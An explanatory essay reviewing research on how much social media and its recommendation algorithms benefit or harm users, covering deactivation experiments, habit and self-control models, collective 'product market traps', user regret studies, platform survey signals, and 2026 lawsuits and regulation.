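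Economists usually get truthful answers by making the offer random. A participant states the lowest payment she would accept, and a computer then draws an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she gives up the service and receives the full offer. Otherwise, she keeps the service and gets no money. If four weeks of Instagram are worth $40 to her, her best answer is $40. If she asks for $60 and the offer is $50, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she asks for $20 and the offer is $30, she gives up something worth $40 for $30.

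Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, used this method with American college students. They made each student a series of offers until they narrowed her price to a $20 range, rather than asking her for a figure. Students wanted about $50 on average to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, but the median was $30, so a minority with very high prices pulled up the average. In an earlier experiment, the median Facebook user wanted $100. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that those users were more active, since the earlier researchers recruited them through Facebook ads.

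These prices are noisy but clearly above zero for most users. A high price may reflect enjoyment, but it may also reflect habit or fear of being the only one among friends who isn't on the service.

### Paying people to leave

The $100 figure comes from *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020). In the same study, a random group of users deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online, watched more television alone and saw more of their family and friends. Their well-being improved and their political views became less polarised, but they knew less about the news.

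After the four weeks, they were free to use Facebook as before, but they used it much less and put a lower price on it. Perhaps they had expected to miss it more, in which case their earlier price rested on a false belief (condition 1). Or the habit may have weakened, and part of the earlier price had reflected how hard it was to stop. They might also have found other ways to keep in touch, so that the earlier price included the one-time effort of switching. In each case, the first price overstated how much they would lose from a longer absence. Allcott and colleagues likewise conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus.

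Knowing less about the news is a real loss, and a scale that measures only mood would not detect it. Someone who wants to be well informed could reasonably stay on Facebook even if it made her slightly less happy.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) later measured the effect on mood more precisely, with about 20 times as many participants as the largest earlier experiment. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. All of them used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and had agreed to leave it for $25 a week. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of a study about leaving social media. After the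 election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

An index of these answers was 0.060 standard deviations better for those who had left Facebook for the full six weeks, and 0.041 better for those who had left Instagram. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they tested. The average psychological treatment in one review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times as much as leaving Facebook did. In exploratory analyses, leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger people, and leaving Instagram helped women under 25 more than other users.

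If the prices people demand to leave the platforms reflected gains in mood, leaving should have made them feel worse. It made them feel slightly better, so they were probably asking to be paid for something else, such as news, contact with relatives or relief from an urge to check the app. Defenders of the platforms can still point out that effects this small are no sign of serious harm.

The small effect also depends on what people did instead. Participants' phone data showed that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The experiment therefore compares Instagram mainly with its closest substitutes, some of which may have similar recommenders. It provides little evidence about how people would feel if they replaced Instagram with something offline.

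The study also recruited only people willing to leave for $25 a week, which excluded those who would probably have lost most by leaving. The median price in the 2018 experiment also worked out to $25 a week, so if prices were similar in 2020, about half of users would have refused. Allcott and colleagues add that the results might differ outside an election or for a longer absence, and that participants knew they were in an experiment. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

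### Separating habit from poor self-control

Neither a price nor a change in mood shows why people use a service so much. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) distinguishes two causes: habit formation, where using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where she uses it more today than she would have chosen in advance. Habit alone need not be bad for her, since people also form habits of running or reading.

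In their model, past use builds up a stock of habit, s:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is her use in period t, and ρ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines how slowly the habit fades. Temptation, γ, represents self-control problems. When she plans ahead, she judges the app by its actual value to her, but when she is deciding how much to use it now, she acts as if each unit of use were worth γ more. Habit and temptation both raise her screen time, so their effects can't be separated using screen time alone.

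The researchers used two treatments to separate them. In spring 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through ads that did not mention smartphones or social media. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To detect habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants to cut down for three weeks, offering $50 for each hour by which they reduced their average daily use, up to $150. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. People without a habit would have returned to their old level as soon as the payments ended, but these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

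Participants knew about the payment three weeks before it began. Someone who fully accounted for their habit would have started cutting down early, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. Participants' early response was only 12% of what the model predicts for such a person, although they correctly predicted that the payment would have lasting effects. This counts against the theory of rational addiction, which assumes that people act on what they know about their habits.

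The researchers tested for self-control problems by giving a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. The tool is useless to someone who always does what she planned, since it can only prevent her from changing her mind. But 78% of those who had the tool set limits low enough to restrict their app use, and kept using the limits until the end of the experiment. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

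Infante and colleagues' objection to purified preferences suggests the question of why what people want when they set a limit should count for more than what they want when they reach it. Part of the answer is that participants in the experiment could change their limits, with effect from the next day, or abandon the tool altogether, which only about 4% did. People who keep a limit for weeks know what it is like to reach it, so their limits are better evidence of what they endorse than a single answer to a survey.

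The long-run effect of temptation is larger than 22 minutes, because using an app less today also weakens the habit. As a simplified example, suppose a limit directly removes 20 minutes a day, and each minute removed in one period reduces use in the next by half a minute. The daily reduction then approaches 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40 minutes. Using their estimates of habit, Allcott and colleagues calculate that eliminating self-control problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%.

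This is probably the best available estimate of how often condition 2 fails, but it implies that weak self-control doesn't explain most use. It also depends on the form of the model and on participants who were not representative of American adults. The share rose when the researchers weighted their results to resemble the population more closely. However, their surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and the researchers expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. The 31% is also a share of all time on these apps, including web browsers, so it doesn't measure the share of recommended videos that people watch against their better judgement.

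Both treatments made participants less likely to use their phones for longer than they intended or to lose sleep because of them. Those who received the payment also reported better concentration, but they were not significantly happier, more satisfied with life, or less anxious or depressed. Much of the phone use that people regret may therefore do little harm to their mood.

### Paying for everyone to leave

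People can also be stuck on a service without any lack of self-control. In an invented example, almost everyone at a university uses a video app. The table shows what four weeks are worth in dollars to one student, compared with four weeks in which nobody there has the app.

| | Other students use the app | Other students have left |
|---|---|---|
| She uses the app | −10 | 25 |
| She doesn't use the app | −50 | 0 |

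Suppose a user is $10 worse off with everyone on an app than she would be if nobody used it. If she leaves alone, that loss grows to $50, because she misses the jokes and plans that everyone else is sharing. She can therefore consistently require at least $40 to leave alone and be willing to pay up to $10 for everyone to leave.

In the 2024 version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues express the difference in two formulas. Suppose a share X of other people use a free product. Then u(1, X) is what the product is worth to a person who also uses it, and u(0, X) is what it is worth to her if she doesn't.

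individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

product market surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

The student's individual surplus is −10 − (−50) = 40, and her product market surplus is −10 − 0 = −10. Bursztyn and colleagues call this combination of a positive individual surplus and a negative product market surplus a product market trap. Earlier studies assumed that other people's use doesn't affect non-users, and so treated the two surpluses as equal.

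The researchers measured both quantities with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked users how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much users would need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to leave in exchange for money. Finally, they asked users to value an outcome in which every participating student left, including themselves.

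To give the last question real consequences, the researchers told students that they would carry out a mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. One randomly chosen student might then decide for everyone. The others would be paid whatever they had said they needed, so that student did not have to worry about making them worse off.

| What users were valuing | TikTok | Instagram |
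|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| Leaving after the researchers had asked the others to leave | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Users who would be better off if everyone left | 60% | 46% |

The averages imply that a typical user would be about $79 worse off as the only student without TikTok than on a campus where nobody had it (24 + 55). For Instagram, the figure is $53. Most of TikTok's apparent value in the first row is therefore the cost of being left out.

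The second row suggests that a voluntary agreement to leave would not last. After the researchers had asked the others to leave, users still wanted $39 on average to stay off TikTok, so they would have a reason to go back. This may be because they would enjoy being among the few on campus who still had access. People elsewhere would also still be on TikTok, so the results only describe a campus without it.

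People who didn't use the apps had even more to gain. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of participants who didn't use TikTok and 56% of those who didn't use Instagram would have paid something for the others to leave. The Instagram figure is weak evidence, since the 2023 version of the study included only 25 students who didn't use the app.

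### Objections to the trap

Students may not have believed that the mass deactivation would happen. On average, they thought the Instagram deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening. Those who thought deactivation more likely were willing to pay more for it, so disbelief probably made the trap look smaller than it is.

Students may also have answered out of a general dislike of technology companies or of people staring at phones. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps, and found that users placed a large positive value on the apps' existence. This makes it unlikely that the questions themselves produced the negative values. But few people disapprove of others using navigation apps, whereas a student might think TikTok is bad for her classmates whether or not it affects her, so part of the $24 could be a payment for what she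 sees as their own good.

Self-control problems could also explain some answers to the last question, because the student's own account would be closed too. Someone who can't stay off TikTok might pay for that help even if she didn't care who else used it. But she should also be willing to quit on her own without being paid, and only 8% of TikTok users and 14% of Instagram users put no positive value on staying when they considered quitting alone.

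The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. The researchers also asked students directly whether they would prefer a world without each platform, and 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. Instagram is the bigger trap by this measure, but TikTok is by the dollar measure. Individual students' answers to the two kinds of question were strongly correlated, but the overall results are too inconsistent to rank the platforms.

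In the 2023 version, only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to join the deactivation study. Those who declined gave reasons such as privacy and not wanting to be off the app while their friends were still on it. The sample may therefore have missed some of the people with the strongest fear of missing out. All the participants were students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than those of older adults.

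Despite these doubts, the experiment is strong evidence that condition 4 can fail on a large scale. The trap does not depend on false beliefs or weak will, so a better-informed or more disciplined student would make the same choice.

The trap also affects how to interpret the deactivation experiments, which removed scattered individuals while their friends stayed. If people who left Facebook felt left out, their small improvement in mood understates how much better they would have felt if everyone had left. But they could still hear about events from friends who had stayed, and a mass departure would remove that benefit. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

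A company can profit from the trap by making it more unpleasant not to use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's green message bubbles, which show iPhone users that the other person has a different phone. Platforms in some of the theoretical models also raised demand by making it worse to be a non-user. In their 2026 brief, Bursztyn and colleagues argue that regulators should restrict platform and algorithm features that increase the fear of being left out. Among users who wished their network would leave, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave this fear as their main reason for staying.

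People can also be trapped by what others post. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) models users who can gain popularity by expressing an opinion they don't hold. If many people are neutral on a heated topic but partisan posts get more approval, each neutral person gains by posting something partisan, and neutral posts disappear. The neutral users then have to read a feed full of opinions they don't share, and they can end up worse off than if everyone had been honest. In this model, frequent posting by neutral users doesn't show that they like the result.

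### From the service to its recommendations

None of these results shows how much of a service's value or harm comes from its recommender. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that Facebook worsened students' mental health when it spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed then, so a social network can do harm without one, and presumably also good, by helping people find old friends or organise a party.

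Participants in the 2020 deactivation experiment could still use Messenger and WhatsApp, so the results exclude most of the value of private messages. They still combine the value of friends' posts with that of the algorithm's selections, because participants lost both. TikTok relies more than Instagram on an algorithm that finds videos by strangers, and TikTok users were willing to pay more than Instagram users for everyone to leave their app. That might reflect badly on TikTok's recommendations, but the apps differ in many other ways, and the researchers studied them in separate surveys.

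The experiments on ranked feeds isolate the recommender better, because they leave people's friends, messages and accounts in place. Kalra's plan to ask TipTop users how much they would pay for personalisation would combine that design with a measure of value. For example, a woman might want $50 to leave Instagram for a month but only $5 to lose its recommended posts and keep the rest. Her reluctance to leave would have little to do with the recommendations. The question about leaving together would be useful here too, because she might even pay $3 to have the recommendations switched off for everyone if she looks at them mainly to keep up with what her friends are talking about.

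## What users report and what companies measure

A price for a whole service doesn't show which parts of it a user would rather do without. To find out, researchers have asked people which features they regret using. Companies ask similar questions about individual posts and videos.

### What people regret

In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues treat a user's regret about using an app as her own judgement that she would have got more out of doing something else.

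The researchers followed 29 young Android users in South Korea for a week. They used software to detect which features of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and KakaoTalk (a Korean messaging app) each person used, and asked which ones they regretted using. People regretted checking posts from accounts they followed after they had run out of new ones. They also regretted getting sidetracked by recommendations near a feature they had meant to use, such as the suggested posts beside Instagram's search function, and watching "just a bit more" of the recommended short videos.

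In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected finer detail from 17 American adults. When participants opened an app during a sampled session, they answered a prompt about why, and the software then took a screenshot every five seconds. Each evening, they reviewed the screenshots and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they regretted each session. An AI model sorted 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps by activity. In a test, its labels matched those of human judges 79% of the time.

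Participants most regretted opening an app with no specific goal, followed by opening one to browse social media. They regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended content more than those spent on accounts they followed, searching or private messages. Reading comments was the only other activity they regretted about as much. When participants meant to communicate with someone on social media, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time.

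This is evidence against the recommendations, but it doesn't prove they caused the regret. Someone avoiding a tax return may open Instagram without a goal, drift into the recommended videos and regret the lost half hour, but they might have regretted a half hour of solitaire just as much. One participant regretted using Facebook less when it was for "a nice break" than when it was to procrastinate. Researchers could isolate the effect of recommendations by hiding them on randomly chosen days and comparing users' regret on days with and without them.

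Data on regret can also help test Kleinberg and colleagues' proposal to compare how long people want to spend on an app with how long they stay. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 people after a total of 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. When the researchers included both in one model, the estimated effect of length fell by half, from 0.36 to 0.18. Someone may therefore regret a planned hour less than a five-minute visit that stretched to twenty. But participants judged the gap themselves, and people who regret a session may be more likely to say they meant to stop sooner.

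Users also regretted sessions more when they took place at night or followed the use of a productivity app, which fits the idea that regret depends on what a session displaces. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study of 86,402 sessions in which length did not predict how meaningful or problematic a session felt, although length did help predict regret in Guo and colleagues' data. On this evidence, hours of use are a poor measure of either harm or benefit.

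### Feeling in control of YouTube

Recommendations drive more than 70% of the time people spend watching YouTube, close to Netflix's 80%. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) asked 120 American users to name three things that made them feel more in control of their time in YouTube's mobile app and three that made them feel less in control. The participants were fairly heavy users, watching a median of 101 minutes a day.

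| Feature of the app | Times participants mentioned it | Share of mentions that said it reduced control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Advertisements | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions to channels | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |

Recommendations account for most viewing, but participants also named them more often than any other feature as reducing their control. In all 42 comments about irrelevant recommendations, participants said that these reduced their control, for example because they had to scroll past videos they had already seen. More accurate predictions would help with that. But participants also reported reduced control in 53% of the 45 comments about relevant recommendations. Some said they kept agreeing to "just one more" video because the next one looked worth watching, a problem that more accurate predictions could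 make worse.

A sense of control is not the same as benefit, though. In a second study, Lukoff and colleagues showed 13 people alternative designs for the app. Participants wanted more control when they had a specific purpose, such as following a recipe, but were happy to let the app take over when they wanted to relax. The survey also required everyone to name three things that reduced their control, so it shows which features came to mind but not how much they bothered people.

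### Why people's answers can mislead

In the YouTube survey, participants gave 28 answers that credited their own willpower for keeping them in control, and only one that blamed it for their lack of control. This is a small reason for caution about self-reports, because people may take credit when they stop watching on time and blame the app when they don't.

Users may also describe the person they would like to be. The nurse who says on a quiet Sunday that she wants to watch history programmes may be sincere, but she isn't tired then, as she will be after a late shift. Asking her about a particular session reduces this problem, though it isn't obvious when to ask. Cho and colleagues asked soon after each session, when people remember it best. Guo and colleagues waited until the evening to give people time to reflect, and used the screenshots to remind them of what they had seen.

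Short studies are also biased toward detecting regret about using a platform rather than regret about leaving it. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people regret actions more in the short term and failures to act more in the long term. A woman may regret tonight's scrolling by bedtime but take years to regret leaving a network where she would have kept in touch with her cousins. A one-week study would record only the first regret, making her use of the network look worse than it may later seem to her.

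The samples are another limitation, because most people would probably refuse to let researchers capture their screens every five seconds, even for the $200 that participants received. Companies can survey far more people as they use a platform. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop about how companies do this. The 18 attendees came from universities, a research institute and seven major platforms, and included former employees of an eighth. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items, such as "Is this post worth your time?", in their ranking.

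Small changes in wording can change users' answers. Workshop participants had often found that answers differed greatly depending on whether the question was if a post makes the user angry or if it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale, since "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube once used a scale with one unfavourable option, "not good", and four favourable ones, the highest being "absolutely outstanding", presumably to spread the answers out.

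A company also chooses which question to ask. Cunningham and colleagues note that it could try different wordings until it found an innocuous one that justified a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen this way can still be true, but they are less independent of what the company already wanted to do.

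The biggest practical difficulty with surveys is that few people see one. Companies therefore train a model on the available answers to predict what everyone else would say. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. The models also draw partly on engagement, so some of what companies call survey data is derived from engagement. Surveys still have the advantage that a company can give them to a random sample of users, while most clicks and comments come from a small minority.

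### What companies learned from long tests

Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. From 2016, Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed as a long-term comparison, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Several platforms represented at the workshop had run similar tests and found that the difference lasted for months or years. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feeds in these tests included much besides predicted engagement, so the tests don't show the effect of ranking by predicted engagement alone.

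Most platforms give substantial weight to "quality" scores, which rate an item independently of who is viewing it. A post that resembles spam might get a low score, as might a website whose visitors come almost entirely from Facebook. In one experiment, Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. The change most affected clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than users with the full ranking.

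YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time, clicks fell at first but more people kept using the site.

In each case, a company that looked only at the first few weeks would have made the wrong decision by its own standards. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch, so this mistake could be common. The most likely explanation is that people click on clickbait, find it disappointing and gradually lose interest in the service. If so, early engagement overstated how much they benefited. But the longer tests judge a ranking by whether people keep coming back, which can reflect habit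 as well as value.

Companies have evidence that conflicts more directly with engagement data. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what the platform allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". An internal Facebook analysis in 2020 found that users rated the most widely seen posts "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often. In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares. It kept using those predictions for other posts, so it had apparently concluded that comments and shares meant different things for different kinds of post.

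Asking users about their lives as a whole is much less informative. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after it changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". It found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months. The change raised the share of users who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on well-being. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on people's lives, since a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few users. A change of 1% across all users might be a change of 10% for a tenth of them.

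Much of this evidence comes from leaked documents, company statements and the recollections of people at the workshop. Platforms may have run other, unpublished tests with different results. For example, several platforms said that at least one of their models of survey answers predicted long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

### Letting one signal define the rest

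Companies have plenty of data on clicks, but clicks are ambiguous evidence of what users value. Survey answers are more explicit but scarce. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) combines an explicit signal with a large amount of ordinary behaviour. The researchers tested the method on notifications that Twitter sent to recommend tweets. Users could press "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that nobody who valued the notification would do so. They call this button the anchor because it fixes what "value" means in their model.

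An invented example shows how the anchor works. Suppose that people value half of their notifications and press "See less often" on 2% of them. All the presses must come from the half that people don't value, so the rate there is 4%. Among notifications that someone opened, the rate is 1%. That is a quarter of 4%, so people didn't value a quarter of the notifications they opened. Opening one therefore implies a 75% chance that the user values it. If the rate is 0.2% for tweets that people shared, sharing implies a 95% chance. In general,

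probability of value = 1 − s/h

where s is the rate of presses among notifications that drew a given response, such as sharing, and h is the rate among all those that people don't value.

The simple formula requires h to be the same whatever else a user did. On Twitter it wasn't, because people often opened a notification to see what it was about before pressing the button. Opened notifications therefore had a high rate of presses, which made opening look like a sign of dislike. The researchers corrected this by letting the chance of a press depend on whether the user had opened the notification, either from her phone's home screen or in the app. The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given what she did. Without any information about her behaviour, the probability is 0.5.

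| What the user did | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification in the app | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched a video in the tweet | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied to the tweet | 0.57 | 0.93 |

A company could then rank items by how likely the user is to value them, given everything she does, instead of choosing a weight for each action by hand. It could also update the model as habits change. For instance, watching a video presumably became a weaker sign of interest when Twitter began to play videos automatically.

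The correction depends on a questionable assumption. Milli and colleagues needed to know how often people open notifications they value and how often they open ones they don't. They estimated this by comparing notifications sent at random with ones chosen by Twitter's algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the algorithm's. They therefore assumed that the recommender adds value, which is part of what a critic would want to test. They describe this step as a rough heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to produce clicks may raise clicks for reasons unrelated to value.

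The anchor also misses some kinds of harm. A user who is furious about a tweet may reply to it without thinking to press "See less often", so the model will probably count her as having valued the tweet. Someone who can't resist celebrity gossip may not press the button either, even if she later wishes she had spent the time differently. Users will also press it only if they notice it and believe it does something.

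The researchers checked their results by looking at whether the order of the signals was plausible, with a reply counting for more than a click. They chose not to judge the method by engagement because it was meant to measure something else. They suggest that comparing its estimates with survey answers about what people value would be a stronger test.

### Whether user controls work

Buttons such as "See less often" are also supposed to help the person who presses them. Most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few per cent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Research on Twitter estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had switched off the algorithmic feed. A company might take this as a sign that nearly everyone is content with the default.

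A test at Meta shows why that would be a mistake. When people had to turn on a setting to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default. If the choice had reflected what people wanted, the default would have made little difference. These figures come from an internal Meta document that the state of Massachusetts quoted in a court case against the company. The state also cites documents from 2022 which found that young users rarely change their settings, and that some find changing their notification settings "overwhelming". One platform at the workshop increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold through measures such as making them easier to find.

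Few people use controls, but those who do give companies valuable information. On Facebook, negative reactions are about 0.5% as common as positive ones. Yet when the company used signals such as hiding a post to predict what other people would dislike, and ranked posts accordingly, a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%. Inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. Groups of users can abuse these signals by reporting or blocking posts just to make them less visible to others, so some platforms limit how much any one person's feedback counts.

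These results show that controls can improve ranking in general, but not that a user who presses a button gets the feed she asked for. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing still made people more satisfied, and other research in which people didn't notice the large effects of working controls. Satisfaction with a control is therefore weak evidence that it works. A proper test would give some users a working button and others a fake one, then compare how often the unwanted content came back after each group pressed it.

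The labels on feedback buttons may also not match users' reasons for pressing them. In the YouTube survey, three participants valued being able to mark videos as "Not interested". One explained, "When I'm tempted but know a video is not educational I can hide it." That person was interested in the video but wanted help avoiding it. YouTube gave users no way to indicate whether they were hiding a video because they disliked it or because it tempted them, although Anwar and colleagues' model suggests that a good recommender would need this information.

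Tools outside the platform avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on its cooperation. Ahmed and colleagues describe a field experiment with 280 people who used One Sec, an app that makes them wait briefly before another app opens and lets them cancel. Participants opened the apps 57% less over six weeks, which suggests that many of the openings had been automatic. But the delay applies equally to friends' messages and recommended videos, so it can't show which of these people were glad to avoid.

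### Courts and regulators in 2026

Companies cite heavy use as a sign of benefit. In several legal disputes in 2026, their opponents cited it as a sign of harm.

In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed features that harmed a Californian woman, now 20, who had used their services since childhood. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026), the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

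American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers concentrated on design, criticising endless scrolling, autoplay and filters that alter a person's appearance. KIRO 7's *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict that faulted them* reports their argument that features like autoplay could make use longer and less intentional. This is a claim that condition 2 fails because users did not endorse the preference they acted on. Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube argued that it is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

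The judge denied both companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and KIRO 7. The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. Meta has also said it will appeal a $375 million penalty in New Mexico, where a jury found in the same week that its platforms harmed children's mental health and safety.

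The Los Angeles verdict is limited evidence about recommendations. A civil jury generally decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, and this one found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in one person's harm. It did not estimate how her life would have gone with a different feed, or separate the effects of recommendations from those of features such as filters. The verdict is also consistent with the experiments in which leaving Facebook or Instagram improved people's mood only slightly, because those experiments measured averages among adults over a few weeks, while the plaintiff had used the platforms for years from a young age.

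The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those to users' physical and mental well-being. In February, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches the Act, citing its endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spend on the app at night and how often users open it. TikTok disputed the finding.

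A company might report both figures to its investors as evidence of success. Neither proves compulsion, since a teenager could open an app twenty times to answer friends. Night-time use is more informative than total hours because it is more likely to displace sleep. This fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that people felt more regret after night-time sessions, although their participants were young adults.

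In July, the Commission issued preliminary findings setting out its case against Facebook and Instagram. A company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission can establish a breach only in a final decision, and can then fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. That decision would be about whether the company had met its legal duties. The Commission could find a breach because a company had assessed its risks badly, without proving how much harm its recommendations had done.

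Australia's proposal, announced in September and not yet law, would give users a right to opt out of algorithmic feeds. Its effect would depend heavily on how platforms presented the choice. If the algorithmic feed remained the default, the figures from Twitter and Meta suggest that few people would leave it, whether or not they preferred it. A regulator could learn more about which feed users prefer by requiring platforms to let them try both for a few weeks and then choose, with neither selected in advance.
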